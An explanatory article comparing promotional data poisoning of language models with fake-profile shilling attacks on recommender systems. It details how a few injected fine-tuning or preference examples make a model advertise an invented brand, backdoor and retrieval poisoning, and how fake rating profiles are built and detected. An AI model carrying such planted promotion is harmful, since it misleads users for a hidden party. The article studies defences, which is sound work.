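# Detecting promotional data poisoning: what defences against fake recommender profiles can and cannot teach

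## What is promotional data poisoning, and why compare it with fake ratings?

Promotional data poisoning means adding examples to a language model's training data so that the trained model favours a brand, person, country or political position. A similar but older attack targets recommender systems, which suggest films, books or products based on other people's ratings. A seller can register fake accounts and use them to give their own product top ratings, so that the system recommends it more often. Researchers have studied these accounts, and how to detect them, for more than twenty years.

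In an early experiment, Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, used about a million ratings of 3,404 films by 7,463 users of MovieLens, a recommendation site run by their research group. They chose 22 films, ranging from unrated to very popular, and added 100 invented users who gave all 22 the highest mark. The average number of these films in a user's list of forty recommendations rose from 0.57 to about 11.5.

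Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the language-model counterpart in *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*. They trained a nine-billion-parameter model on 10,000 examples covering twenty text tasks. Twenty-five of the examples advertised an invented company, Gibble. The trained model mentioned Gibble in 69.4% of its summaries of product reviews. It never did so on other tasks, and a model trained without the 25 examples never mentioned Gibble at all. In one sample, a smaller model trained on the poisoned model's answers was given a customer's warning about glass that broke and cut their feet, and wrote a summary recommending Gibble Shopping instead.

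### How a recommender turns ratings into predictions

A recommender of this type keeps its data in a rating matrix, with a row for each user, a column for each item, and a number in each cell where that user has rated that item. Most cells are empty; in Lam and Riedl's data, about 4% had a rating. Predicting a rating means filling in an empty cell. *GroupLens* (Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues, 1994) describes a system that predicted which Usenet discussion articles a reader would like, using the heuristic that people who agreed in the past will probably agree again. Methods that predict one person's taste from other people's ratings are called collaborative filtering.

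The user-based version, which Lam and Riedl attacked in a tuned form, predicts the rating $p_{u,i}$ that user $u$ would give to item $i$ as follows:

$$p_{u,i} = \bar r_u + \frac{\sum_{v \in U_{u,i}} w_{u,v}\,(r_{v,i} - \bar r_v)}{\sum_{v \in U_{u,i}} |w_{u,v}|}$$

Here $\bar r_u$ is the average of $u$'s ratings. The set $U_{u,i}$ contains the $k$ users most similar to $u$ among those who have rated $i$; Lam and Riedl set $k$ to 20. For each of these neighbours $v$, $r_{v,i}$ is $v$'s rating of the item and $\bar r_v$ is $v$'s average rating, so the difference measures how much higher or lower than usual $v$ rated the item. The weight $w_{u,v}$ is the similarity between $u$ and $v$, based on the Pearson correlation of their ratings on the items both have rated. The correlation is 1 when the two sets of ratings rise and fall together in exact proportion, 0 when they have no linear relation,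 and −1 when one falls in exact proportion as the other rises. Lam and Riedl ignored weights below 0.1 and reduced those based on few shared items.

An invented example shows how a fake profile enters the calculation. Suppose $u$'s average is 3.5 and two neighbours have rated a film. The neighbour with weight 0.8 rated it one point below their own average, and the neighbour with weight 0.4 rated it exactly at theirs. The prediction is 3.5 − 0.8/1.2, or 2.83. Adding a fake profile that has an average of 3.6, gives the film 5, and resembles $u$ closely enough to get a weight of 0.6 raises the prediction to 3.52. A second identical profile raises it to 3.87. The prediction has moved from well below $u$'s average to above it, although no real rating has changed.

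The attacker enters both the high rating for the film and the other ratings that produce the similarity. Resnick and colleagues had considered dishonesty and argued that readers have a reason to rate truthfully, because false ratings make their own later predictions worse. That reasoning works for people who want recommendations, but a fake profile has no reader who would use them. GroupLens also accepted pseudonyms, which its designers counted as a gain in privacy, so the ratings alone don't show whether a profile belongs to a real reader.

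Researchers call the addition of fake profiles shilling or profile injection. A push attack is meant to promote the target item, as in the film experiment, and a nuke attack is meant to demote it. Attack size is the number of fake profiles as a percentage of the real ones, so Lam and Riedl's largest attack was 1.3%.

### How a language model learns from examples

A language model first goes through pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge quantity of ordinary text. The result writes fluently but follows instructions badly. Developers therefore continue the training on a far smaller collection of instruction-response pairs, each a request together with the reply the model should learn to give. This is supervised fine-tuning, also called instruction tuning. For an instruction $p$ and a response made of tokens $r_1, \dots, r_n$, training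 reduces the loss

$$\ell = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log f(r_i \mid p, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1})$$

where $f$ is the probability that the model assigns to a token, given the instruction and the part of the response that comes before it. Lowering the loss makes the written response more probable. The formula treats every token of the response alike, so a brand name at the end of a review summary counts as part of the correct answer in the same way as the summary does.

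The pairs come from many sources. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) lists existing data sets, text generated by other models, and manually curated collections. Chaudhari and colleagues point to outside vendors, whose contractors often work remotely and with little supervision. An attacker could pay a few contractors to slant their replies, and they could defend the slant as a matter of style. This risk is plausible, but it is inferred from how the vendor business works.

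Developers also train on preference data, which records which answers people liked. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same request and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) needs only a like or a dislike for each answer. Some of these judgements come from paid annotators and some from ordinary users pressing a thumbs-up button. Of all a language model's training data, these judgements most resemble the entries of a rating matrix, and they are open to similar abuse. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found that feedback from one user without special access could plant false claims that the retrained model then repeated to others.

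### What separates promotional poisoning from its neighbours

In promotional poisoning, the attacker controls only the data, adding or altering some examples before the developer trains the model in the usual way. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) uses the term data poisoning only for this situation, and model poisoning when the attacker also controls the training procedure. The promoted entity is the brand, person, country or position that benefits. The attack success rate is the share of test outputs that show the behaviour the attacker wanted, and it was 69.4% in the Gibble case.

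The best-known form of data poisoning is the backdoor, in which a model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger. Early attacks on language models used odd strings such as "cf" as triggers. OWASP, an organisation that publishes advice on software security, warns in *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* that backdoors are hard to test for because the tester would have to find the trigger. Promotional poisoning can work without adding a trigger to the input. Fendley and colleagues use the term "identity trigger" for attacks in which the user's ordinary, unaltered request is enough. In the attacks studied in *PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026), the kind of task determines whether the promoted entity appears.

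The lack of a trigger both hinders and helps a defender. A filter that looks for improbable text may find a rare trigger string in the training data, but an example with no trigger lacks that clue. However, the promotion must appear in answers to ordinary users, so a tester who asks the right ordinary question will see it too. The distinction is not strict, since an attacker could also hide an advertisement behind a trigger phrase.

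A newer practice often goes by the same name but works differently. In March 2026 a Chinese consumer-rights broadcast presented a smart wristband, "Apollo-9", that its reporters had made up. *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* (Cheng, 2026) reported that two mainstream AI models began recommending it within hours after a dozen or so promotional articles appeared. Marketers call the technique generative engine optimization, which China Media Project's *ai poisoning* (2026) describes as influencing what AI models "retrieve and endorse". Many chatbots search the web while composing an answer, and here the false material entered through the search. A developer can deal with that by changing what the chatbot retrieves, without retraining the model, and The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026) reported that most chatbots soon described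 the wristband as unreal. Poisoned training data affects the model's weights, so deleting a web page after training does not remove the effect. In an interview for Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026), Lian Yunbo of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology drew the same distinction between faults in what a model has learned and faults in the material it gathers while answering. The two can still overlap, because pages written for a chatbot's search may later end up in training data.

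Intent is harder to establish than mechanism. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) includes the case of a developer who carelessly selects news articles that lean to one side of politics and trains a model on them. The model may acquire the same slant as one that an attacker has poisoned. A screening tool examines only the examples, so it can at best detect that a collection leans towards something. Determining whether anyone arranged the lean requires other evidence.

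### What a detector's numbers mean when poison is rare

General measures of quality are a poor way to detect either kind of attack. None of Lam and Riedl's attacks raised the recommender's average prediction error by more than 0.023 on a five-point scale, even when the target films appeared in many recommendation lists. Chaudhari and colleagues compared poisoned and clean models on parts of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and found similar accuracy. A defender therefore needs a detector that examines the profiles or examples, and needs to know how reliable it is.

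Three measures do most of this work. The true-positive rate is the share of poisoned examples (or fake profiles) that the detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of clean examples (or real profiles) that it flags by mistake. Precision is the share of flagged cases that really are poisoned or fake. The first two describe the detector on a given kind of data, whereas precision also depends on how common the poison is. If $s$ is the poisoned share of the data, $t$ the true-positive rate and $f$ the false-positive rate, then

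$$\text{precision} = \frac{s\,t}{s\,t + (1-s)\,f}$$

Suppose a hypothetical detector has a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%. In a collection of 100,000 training examples, of which 100 are poisoned, it would flag 90 of the poisoned examples and 4,995 of the 99,900 clean ones. Fewer than two in every hundred flagged examples would be poisoned. The table also shows results for the same detector on a collection with ten times as much poison, and at the proportions from the two opening experiments.

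| Data | Poisoned or fake | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 examples | 100 | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| 100,000 examples | 1,000 | 900 | 4,950 | 15.4% |
| 10,000 examples, as in Chaudhari and colleagues | 25 | about 23 | about 499 | 4.3% |
| 7,563 accounts, as in Lam and Riedl | 100 | 90 | about 373 | 19.4% |

For precision to reach one half in the first row, the detector's false-positive rate would have to be about 55 times lower, at about 0.09%. Precision may be even lower with large training sets. A study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute found that as few as 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of four sizes, and that the number needed did not grow with the size of the model or its training data. The result may not apply to promotion, because the study tested backdoors.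 If it does, the poisoned documents needed would make up a smaller share of a larger collection, which would lower the detector's precision.

A detector with low precision can still be useful. A developer with plenty of data might be willing to discard all 5,085 flagged examples in the first row, provided the clean ones among them are a random sample. They may well not be, because a filter for promotional language would tend to flag honest answers to people who asked which product to buy. A model that never saw such answers would be worse at giving them. Ten poisoned examples would also remain in the training data. Sun and colleagues found that ten among 1,000 were enough for a success rate above 70% in eleven of twelve models, each in its most vulnerable setting, although ten among some 95,000 is a far smaller proportion. In a recommender, wrongly flagging a profile means that a real person's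 honest ratings stop counting.

Researchers have had two decades to improve on such figures, and they have also developed robust methods, which limit the harm of fake profiles without having to identify them. Each of these defences relies on some feature of rating data. For example, comparing two accounts by the films both have rated requires accounts and a shared list of films, but a fine-tuning example may have no record of who wrote it and no equivalent of that list. We therefore need to ask which features of the data each defence depends on, and whether fine-tuning data has them too.

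## How do fake profiles push an item in a recommender system?

A fake profile has to rate other items besides the target. Otherwise, a user-based recommender could not compute the profile's similarity to real users and would not count it among anyone's neighbours. Attacks differ mainly in those other ratings.

*Understanding Shilling Attacks and Their Detection Traits* (Sundar, Li and colleagues, 2020) divides a fake profile into four parts. The target item gets the highest rating in a push attack. The selected items are a small set the attacker picks to make the profile resemble either as many real users as possible or a particular group of them. The filler items, usually chosen at random, get ratings that help the profile pass for an ordinary account. The remaining items are left unrated. The four best-known attacks fill these parts as follows.

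| Attack | Selected items | Filler ratings | What the attacker must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | Random, around the average of all ratings in the system | That one average, and roughly how widely ratings spread |
| Average | None | Random, around each item's own average | The average rating of every filler item |
| Bandwagon | Bestsellers, with the top mark | As in the random attack | Which items are popular |
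| Segment | Favourites of one group of users, with the top mark | The lowest mark | What that group likes |

The random attack needs the least information. Lam and Riedl drew its filler ratings from a normal distribution with mean 3.6 and standard deviation 1.1. These values matched MovieLens as a whole, and an outsider could estimate them from a sample. The ratings reflect nobody's taste, but if an attacker adds enough profiles, some will correlate with a real user's ratings by chance, because the lists being compared are short. For a user with 50 ratings, roughly a quarter of random profiles would have a correlation above 0.1, the minimum weight at which Lam and Riedl's recommender counted someone as a neighbour.

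The average attack relies less on luck. A profile built from the films' average ratings correlates with a large part of the public, because most people like many of the films that are generally liked. Many sites display those averages. Mobasher, Burke and colleagues (2005) add in *Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems* that the attack can work just as well against a user-based recommender when it covers only a small subset of the items, so the attacker has less information to collect. The bandwagon attack needs no data from the site, because bestseller lists are public and nearly every user has rated some bestsellers.

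### A worked example

In this made-up example, five users have rated some films from 1 to 5, and the system has to predict Ana's rating of the target film. It uses the user-based formula from the previous section with at most three neighbours, and ignores negative similarities. The last column shows each user's rating of the target minus their own average rating.

| | Film A | Film B | Film C | Film D | Target | Similarity to Ana | Target minus own average |
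|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | ? | | |
| Ben | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.80 | −0.8 |
| Cleo | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.89 | −1.6 |
| Dev | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | −1.00 | +1.6 |
| Eva | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0.32 | 0 |
| Fake 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0.89 | +1.6 |
| Fake 2 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 0.89 | +1.6 |

Before the attack, Ana's neighbours are Ben, Cleo and Eva. Her own average is 3, so the prediction is

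$$3 + \frac{0.80(-0.8) + 0.89(-1.6) + 0.32(0)}{0.80 + 0.89 + 0.32} = 1.97$$

The attacker has never seen Ana's ratings and works from the real users' average ratings for films A to D, which are 3.8, 3.2, 2.8 and 2.2. For the first fake profile, the attacker rounds these to whole marks. For the second, the attacker shifts two of the rounded ratings by one mark so that the profiles are not identical. Both profiles are closer to Ana's than Ben's and Eva's are, so they replace Ben and Eva among her three neighbours. The three neighbours now have equal weight, and the prediction becomes 3 + (−1.6 + 1.6 + 1.6)/3, or 3.53. If the system had no limit on the number of neighbours, Ben and Eva would still count and the prediction would be 3.21.

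### How researchers measure success

The change from 1.97 to 3.53 is a prediction shift of 1.56. In general, if $p_{u,i}$ is the prediction for user $u$ and item $i$ before the attack and $p'_{u,i}$ the prediction after it, the average prediction shift over a set of users $U$ is

$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u \in U} \left(p'_{u,i} - p_{u,i}\right)$$

A large shift in an item's predicted rating may still be useless to the attacker. Lam and Riedl point out that moving a prediction from 2 to 3 matters far less than moving it from 4 to 5, because only items near the top of the scale reach a recommendation list. Researchers therefore also report the hit ratio, the share of users whose top $N$ recommendations include the target item. Lam and Riedl use a similar measure for attacks with several targets, the average number of target films in a user's top forty.

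### What the founding experiments found

O'Mahony and colleagues (2004), in *Collaborative Recommendation*, separated two aspects of robustness, the accuracy and the stability of recommendations when some ratings are false. In work that Lam and Riedl built on, they showed that added profiles could raise or lower predictions in a user-based system. One of their attacks copied whole profiles of real users and added a high rating for the target item. This showed that the recommendation method was unstable, but few attackers could obtain the profiles. O'Mahony, Hurley and Silvestre (2005), in *Recommender Systems*, found that attacks could succeed even if the attacker knew little about the ratings.

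Lam and Riedl ran 24 experiments, covering every combination of two recommenders, two attacks (random and average), two aims (push and nuke) and three numbers of fake profiles (25, 50 and 100). Each fake profile rated every film in the system, because a profile with few ratings would have shared few films with real users and so carried little weight. The table gives the results for push attacks with 100 profiles.

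| Recommender | Attack | Prediction shift | Target films in the top forty, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-based | Random | 0.83 | 0.57 → 10.0 |
| User-based | Average | 1.30 | 0.57 → 11.5 |
| Item-based | Random | 0.07 | 0.24 → 0.8 |
| Item-based | Average | 0.47 | 0.24 → 0.5 |

Even 25 profiles of the average type moved user-based predictions by 1.03, so most of the effect came from the first few profiles. Films with few ratings gained the most places in the user-based lists because the formula only lets people who have rated an item be neighbours for it, so a hundred fake raters easily outnumber seven real ones. New products also have few ratings, and they are the products sellers most want to promote.

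A colleague suggested that the user-based method did badly only because it used 20 neighbours, so fake profiles could easily displace real ones. Lam and Riedl repeated some of the experiments with 500 neighbours. The results differed little, and the larger neighbourhood was slightly easier to attack overall. So displacement, as in Ana's case, is only part of the explanation.

Studies disagree about how many items a fake profile needs to rate. Williams, Bhaumik and colleagues (2006) write in *Evaluation of Profile Injection Attacks In Collaborative Recommender Systems* that a random attack usually has to rate every item to be effective, whereas an average attack needs to rate only a few. Sundar and colleagues ran random attacks whose profiles rated only 2% of the films, and still got a film with an average rating of 1.9 into people's top-forty lists. Their attack became less effective when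 the profiles rated more films. Differences between the recommenders may explain the disagreement, since a system that gives less weight to similarities based on few shared items favours profiles with many ratings.

### Why item-based methods resist some attacks

Item-based collaborative filtering compares items with each other. It predicts $u$'s rating of item $i$ from $u$'s own ratings of similar items:

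$$p_{u,i} = \frac{\sum_{j \in J} s_{i,j}\, r_{u,j}}{\sum_{j \in J} s_{i,j}}$$

Here $J$ contains the $k$ items most similar to $i$ among those $u$ has rated, and $s_{i,j}$ is the similarity of items $i$ and $j$. Mobasher and colleagues, like Lam and Riedl, used the adjusted cosine:

$$s_{i,j} = \frac{\sum_{v}(r_{v,i}-\bar r_v)(r_{v,j}-\bar r_v)}{\sqrt{\sum_{v}(r_{v,i}-\bar r_v)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{v}(r_{v,j}-\bar r_v)^2}}$$

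where the sums run over the users $v$ who have rated both items. Two items are similar if people who rate one above their own average also rate the other above it.

A fake profile's high rating for the target no longer enters the prediction directly. It can only change which items count as similar, and real users' ratings of those items also affect this. In a random attack, the fake ratings for other items fall randomly above and below the profile's average, so their contributions to the similarity largely cancel out, which explains why the shift is only 0.07.

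Mobasher and colleagues designed the segment attack to get round this protection. Suppose a fake profile gives 5 to the target and to three horror films, and 1 to forty filler films. Its average rating is 1.36. The ratings for the target and each horror film are 3.64 above that average, which adds 13.2 to the numerator of their similarity score. Each filler film's rating is 0.36 below the average, which subtracts 1.3 from the numerator of its similarity to the target. The system then treats the target as a horror film and predicts a high rating for anyone who has rated horror films highly. People who dislike horror get a low prediction, but a seller may not mind. In Mobasher and colleagues' example, an author of children's fantasy would rather reach Harry Potter fans than readers of gardening books.

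They tested this on a smaller MovieLens set with 943 users and 1,682 films, attacking 50 films one at a time. The targeted users had each given a rating of 4 or 5 to at least three of *Alien*, *Psycho*, *The Shining*, *Jaws* and *The Birds*. In the same setting, Williams and colleagues report that about ten fake profiles, an attack size of 1%, moved item-based predictions for these users by 0.6. The user-based method was still more vulnerable. The 0.6 shift is somewhat larger than the 0.47 from Lam and Riedl's strongest push attack on the item-based method, although the data sets differ. The segment attack also needs less information, since the attacker does not have to know the films' average ratings.

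*Toward trustworthy recommender systems* (2007), a longer study by the same group, concluded that both types are highly vulnerable to specific attacks, and that hybrids, which also use information about the items themselves, may be more robust. Linden (2007), in *Attacking recommender systems*, quotes the study's finding that "item-based proved far more robust overall". Later results broadly agree. Deldjoo, Di Noia and Merra (2019), in *Assessing the Impact of a User-Item Collaborative Attack on Class of Users*, attacked one chosen user at a time. In one attack, they created an account with some of the victim's known preferences, collected the recommendations it received, and used these as selected items. On a sample of Yelp business ratings, small attacks of 2 to 50 profiles put the target in the top ten for 75% of the less active users under the user-based method and 6.7% under the item-based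 one. But among active MovieLens users, the same attack succeeded slightly more often under the item-based method (10.8%) than the user-based one (9.2%). Item-based filtering is therefore a sensible default, but its advantage depends on the attack and the data.

### Profiles computed from the model or generated to look real

The attacks so far follow rules of thumb. Later researchers let the recommender itself determine the fake ratings. If $R$ is the real data, $F$ the set of fake profiles and $\theta$ the recommender's internal numbers, the attacker looks for

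$$\max_{F}\; A(\theta^*) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} L(\theta;\, R \cup F)$$

$L$ is the error that training reduces, and $A$ measures how strongly the trained system recommends the target. The problem has two levels because every change to the fake ratings changes the result of training, and the attacker can tell whether the change helped only from the trained system.

Li and colleagues (2016) applied this idea to matrix factorisation. That method gives each user and each item a short list of numbers, and predicts a rating by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Training adjusts the lists until the predictions fit the known ratings. An attacker with a copy of the system can calculate the gradient, which shows how a small change in each fake rating would alter the trained lists and so the predictions for the target. The attacker changes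 the ratings in the direction that most helps the target, then repeats the calculation. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *RecAD*, describe similar attacks on recommenders that treat users and items as a network, and on ones that predict a person's next choice. They also identify two weaknesses. The attacker must know what type of recommender is in use, and the calculation treats ratings as continuous, so rounding them to permitted values loses some of the effect.

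A third family of attacks trains a neural network to produce the fake profiles. Many of these attacks use a generative adversarial network, in which one network generates profiles and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones, which makes the generated profiles more realistic. An attack called AUSH starts from templates based on known data, which makes its profiles harder to detect. Other methods work when the attacker can see only the recommendations that a few accounts receive, and they learn from that feedback by trial and error.

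Wang and colleagues compared eight attacks under the same conditions. On Amazon game ratings, the target's hit ratio in the top fifty was 0.03% with no attack, 4.6% with the average attack and 43.9% with AUSH, which had access to a fifth of the data. The attacks were much weaker on the other data sets. On MovieLens, the best attack raised the ratio from 3.0% to 4.6%, and the average attack lowered it to 1.7%. On Yelp, all four rule-of-thumb attacks left the target worse off than no attack. The rule-of-thumb attacks were designed around the neighbour formulas, so they may well fail against a recommender that works differently. The neural attacks were not uniformly better. One of them, Legup, was the strongest of the eight on Amazon when measured by the top ten, but on Yelp it also did worse than no attack.

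Fake profiles can include written reviews as well as ratings. According to Data Skeptic's *Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems*, a podcast episode with a researcher who tests detectors on MovieLens, attackers now use large language models to write reviews that seem more authentic. A review can influence shoppers, and it can also influence the ranking if the recommender uses review text or item descriptions. The experiments above used only ratings and similar records of behaviour, so they don't measure how much generated text adds to an attack.

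### What is known about real platforms

Evidence from real platforms is thin, and much of it concerns related practices. Lam and Riedl cite Sony Pictures, which admitted in June 2001 that it had promoted films with quotations from invented critics, but that case involved no recommender. They also mention eBay members who bought good feedback from other members, though eBay's feedback scores rate traders and do not predict anyone's taste. They add that Amazon found abuse of its recommenders at least twice. Wang and colleagues say that researchers have manipulated recommendations on YouTube, Amazon and Yelp in experiments. These experiments show that such attacks are feasible but do not measure how often sellers carry them out.

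Lam and Riedl also looked for fake profiles on their own site, MovieLens. They did their study partly because a long-standing user was convinced that people were shilling new films. They searched hard for ratings that looked like such shilling and found none. However, MovieLens sells nothing, so a film company would gain less from shilling there than in a shop.

Linden suggests that such attacks might be less common than the simulations imply because the reward is small. Spam on a list of the most popular items reaches every visitor, whereas a fake profile affects only the users whose neighbours include it. A reader of the post added that Amazon's recommendations rest mainly on purchases, which cost money to fake. These arguments are plausible, but they date from 2007 and are hard for outsiders to check. Data Skeptic notes that companies rarely publish data on attacks for fear of helping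 attackers, so researchers who want to test a detector usually have to make the fake profiles themselves.

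## How can a single fake profile be recognised?

Many detectors score one profile at a time. They compute a few numbers from its ratings, such as how far the ratings are from other people's or how many films they cover, and look for values that real users seldom produce. In *Profile Injection Attack Detection for Securing Collaborative Recommender Systems*, Williams (2006) explains that fake profiles should differ from real ones because attackers design them to shift recommendations as far as possible with as few accounts as possible, whereas real users rate what they happen to have watched. But these detectors can also flag real users with odd tastes, to whom collaborative filtering is especially useful.

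### Distance from other people's ratings

A push attack usually gives the top mark to an item that other people like less. In 2005 Chirita, Nejdl and Zamfir proposed a measure based on this, rating deviation from mean agreement (RDMA):

$$\text{RDMA}_u = \frac{1}{N_u}\sum_{i}\frac{|r_{u,i}-\bar r_i|}{NR_i}$$

The sum runs over the $N_u$ items that user $u$ has rated, $\bar r_i$ is item $i$'s average rating, and $NR_i$ is the number of ratings the item has received. The table below uses made-up numbers to compare a real user with a fake profile from an average attack. Nine real users gave the target film an average rating of 2.0, and the fake rating raises the average to 2.3.

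| Film | Average | Number of ratings | Real user's rating | Distance ÷ number | Fake profile's rating | Distance ÷ number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.2 | 400 | 5 | 0.0020 | 4 | 0.0005 |
| B | 3.8 | 250 | 2 | 0.0072 | 4 | 0.0008 |
| C | 3.4 | 100 | 5 | 0.0160 | 3 | 0.0040 |
| D | 3.0 | 50 | 1 | 0.0400 | 3 | 0 |
| E | 3.2 | 40 | 4 | 0.0200 | – | – |
| Target | 2.3 | 10 | – | – | 5 | 0.2700 |
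| **RDMA** | | | | **0.017** | | **0.055** |

Without the division by the number of ratings, the real user would look more suspicious than the fake profile. The real user's ratings lie 1.4 marks from the averages, against 0.7 for the fake, whose filler ratings were copied from those averages. The division reverses this order. Disagreeing with 400 people about a well-known film now adds almost nothing to the score, and nearly all of the fake's score comes from the target. Films with few ratings are also the easiest to push, so the measure gives the most weight to the films most likely to be attacked.

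It gives the same weight to an honest high rating of an obscure film. If the real user in the table had also loved the target, their RDMA would have been 0.059, higher than the fake's.

Williams, Burke, Mobasher and Bhaumik at DePaul University added two variants of RDMA. Weighted deviation from mean agreement (WDMA) divides by the square of each film's number of ratings, which gives obscure films even more weight. In the example, the fake's score is about three times the real user's under RDMA and about 18 times under WDMA. Weighted degree of agreement (WDA) is RDMA without the division by $N_u$, so an attacker can't dilute the score by adding harmless filler ratings.

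All three become weaker as the attack grows. RDMA, for example, measures distance from the general opinion, and a large attack shifts that opinion towards the fake profiles' ratings. Suppose 50 fake profiles give the target 5. Its average rises to 4.5 and its number of ratings to 59, so the target adds only 0.008 to each fake profile's sum. If the figures for the other films stay the same, each fake profile's RDMA falls to 0.003, well below the real user's.

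### Similarity to neighbours, and length

An average attack works because its profiles correlate with many real users. Chirita and colleagues used that against the attacker with a measure called degree of similarity with top neighbours (DegSim), which averages a profile's similarity to the $k$ profiles closest to it:

$$\text{DegSim}_u = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{v \in \text{top } k} w_{u,v}$$

A high value is suspicious in an average attack, but a random attack can produce suspiciously low values. Williams set $k$ to 450, about half the profiles in the system, and found that random-attack profiles covering more than 40% of the films stood out because they resembled other users too little. Average-attack profiles stood out when they were short. The measure did badly on profiles of middling length, which most real users have. Williams therefore added a version that uses only the two nearest neighbours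 and reduces the similarity when two profiles share few ratings. The nearest neighbours of a fake profile are usually other fakes from the same attack, so this version already uses the resemblance within a group, which methods such as principal component analysis use more fully.

Length variance (LengthVar) compares the number of ratings in a profile, $n_u$, with the average number $\bar n$:

$$\text{LengthVar}_u = \frac{|n_u-\bar n|}{\sum_{k}(n_k-\bar n)^2}$$

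The denominator is the same for every profile, so the ranking depends only on how far a profile's length is from the average. In the MovieLens set that Williams used, the average user had rated about 106 of the 1,682 films. Few people would enter a thousand ratings by hand, but a program can do so easily. Lam and Riedl's fake profiles, which rated every film, would have stood out on this measure alone.

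### Measures built for one type of attack

These general measures often fail to distinguish fake profiles from those of eccentric but real users, especially when the profiles are short. The DePaul group therefore also designed measures that test for the pattern of a particular attack.

Mean variance (MeanVar) looks for an average attack. The detector takes each item with the top mark in turn, treats it as the suspected target $t$, and calculates how closely the remaining ratings follow the item averages:

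$$\text{MeanVar}(t,u) = \frac{1}{|P_u|-1}\sum_{i \in P_u,\, i \neq t}(r_{u,i}-\bar r_i)^2$$

$P_u$ is the set of items in the profile, and the detector keeps the lowest result. In the example above, the fake profile gets 0.06. The real user gets 2.13, the lower of the results for the two films they rated 5. Hardly any real users rate items as close to the item averages as the fake profile does. For random attacks, a similar measure checks whether the filler ratings correlate only weakly with the item averages.

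Filler mean target difference (FMTD) is meant for segment and bandwagon attacks, which give top marks to several items. It compares the average rating of the items with the top mark, $m_u^{\text{top}}$, with the average rating of all the other items in the profile, $m_u^{\text{rest}}$:

$$\text{FMTD}_u = \left|\,m_u^{\text{top}} - m_u^{\text{rest}}\,\right|$$

The detector then subtracts the average value for all users. Before that subtraction, a segment profile with 5 for the horror films and 1 for everything else scores 4, the highest possible on a five-point scale. The fake in the table scores 1.5, less than the real user's 2.7, so this measure would miss it.

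Published definitions of these measures differ, so they should be checked before reuse. Sundar and colleagues describe WDA as the numerator of RDMA, but their printed formula squares the number of ratings. Yang (2015), in *Detecting Abnormal Profiles in Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems*, gives a MeanVar formula that uses the user's own average instead of the item's, so it measures something else.

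### Training a classifier on the measures

No single measure works against every attack, so the DePaul group combined them in a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to assign new cases to a category. Training it on the raw ratings would be impractical, because most ratings are missing and the training set would need examples for every possible target. Williams instead reduced each profile to 15 numbers, including separate push and nuke versions of the measures for particular attacks. One of the 15 also uses other profiles, counting how often the same item appears as a suspected target.

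The experiments used the MovieLens set of 943 users on which Mobasher and colleagues had tested the segment attack. Williams split the data in half and added simulated fake profiles to both parts. Williams trained the classifier on the first half, with 19 attacks of different types and filler sizes (the share of all films that a fake profile rates as filler), and tested it on the second, with 50 target films attacked one at a time. For the segment attack, the training profiles were aimed at Harrison Ford fans and the test profiles at horror fans, so the classifier could not simply memorise the films. The recommender ignored any profile that the classifier flagged.

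Williams compared the measures by their information gain, the number of bits by which knowing a measure's value reduces uncertainty about whether a profile is fake. At an attack size of 5%, or 47 fakes among 943 real users, a perfect measure would score 0.276. The results below are averages over eight filler sizes from 3% to 100%.

| Measure | Random | Average | Bandwagon | Segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
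| LengthVar | 0.267 | 0.267 | 0.267 | 0.269 |
| WDMA | 0.248 | 0.238 | 0.248 | 0.229 |
| RDMA | 0.240 | 0.229 | 0.240 | 0.239 |
| DegSim ($k$ = 450) | 0.161 | 0.116 | 0.180 | 0.180 |
| FMTD | 0.130 | 0.189 | 0.131 | 0.276 |
| MeanVar | 0.099 | 0.093 | 0.100 | 0.222 |

FMTD separated segment profiles from real ones perfectly. MeanVar was less useful than the general measures against the average attack, which the group designed it to detect. The result for LengthVar is suspiciously good. Its average is so close to the maximum that it must also have worked at filler sizes where the fakes were about as long as ordinary profiles. A likely explanation is that all the fakes in a simulated attack had exactly the same length, which a real attacker could easily avoid.

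In tests at an attack size of 1%, the trained classifier found the great majority of random and bandwagon profiles at every filler size. It missed more average and segment profiles when the filler size was small, and at an attack size of 0.5% it detected segment profiles very poorly. For random, average and bandwagon attacks with 3% filler, the true-positive rate slowly fell as the attack grew, as the RDMA example suggests. The rate rose for segment attacks, because their profiles are so alike that having more of them makes them easier to spot.

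With no attack under way, the classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of real users. Ignoring them raised the average prediction error from 0.7742 to 0.7772, which was not statistically significant. The loss may be greater for people with unusual tastes, because the eccentric users they depend on are the most likely to be flagged. An overall average would not show this. A 3% rate also makes precision low. In a 1% attack, with nine fakes among 943 real users, the classifier would flag about 28 real users. Even if it found all nine fakes, three-quarters of the flagged profiles would be real. *Unsupervised Shilling Detection for Collaborative Filtering* also criticises the detectors of the time for low precision and for needing a large amount of training data.

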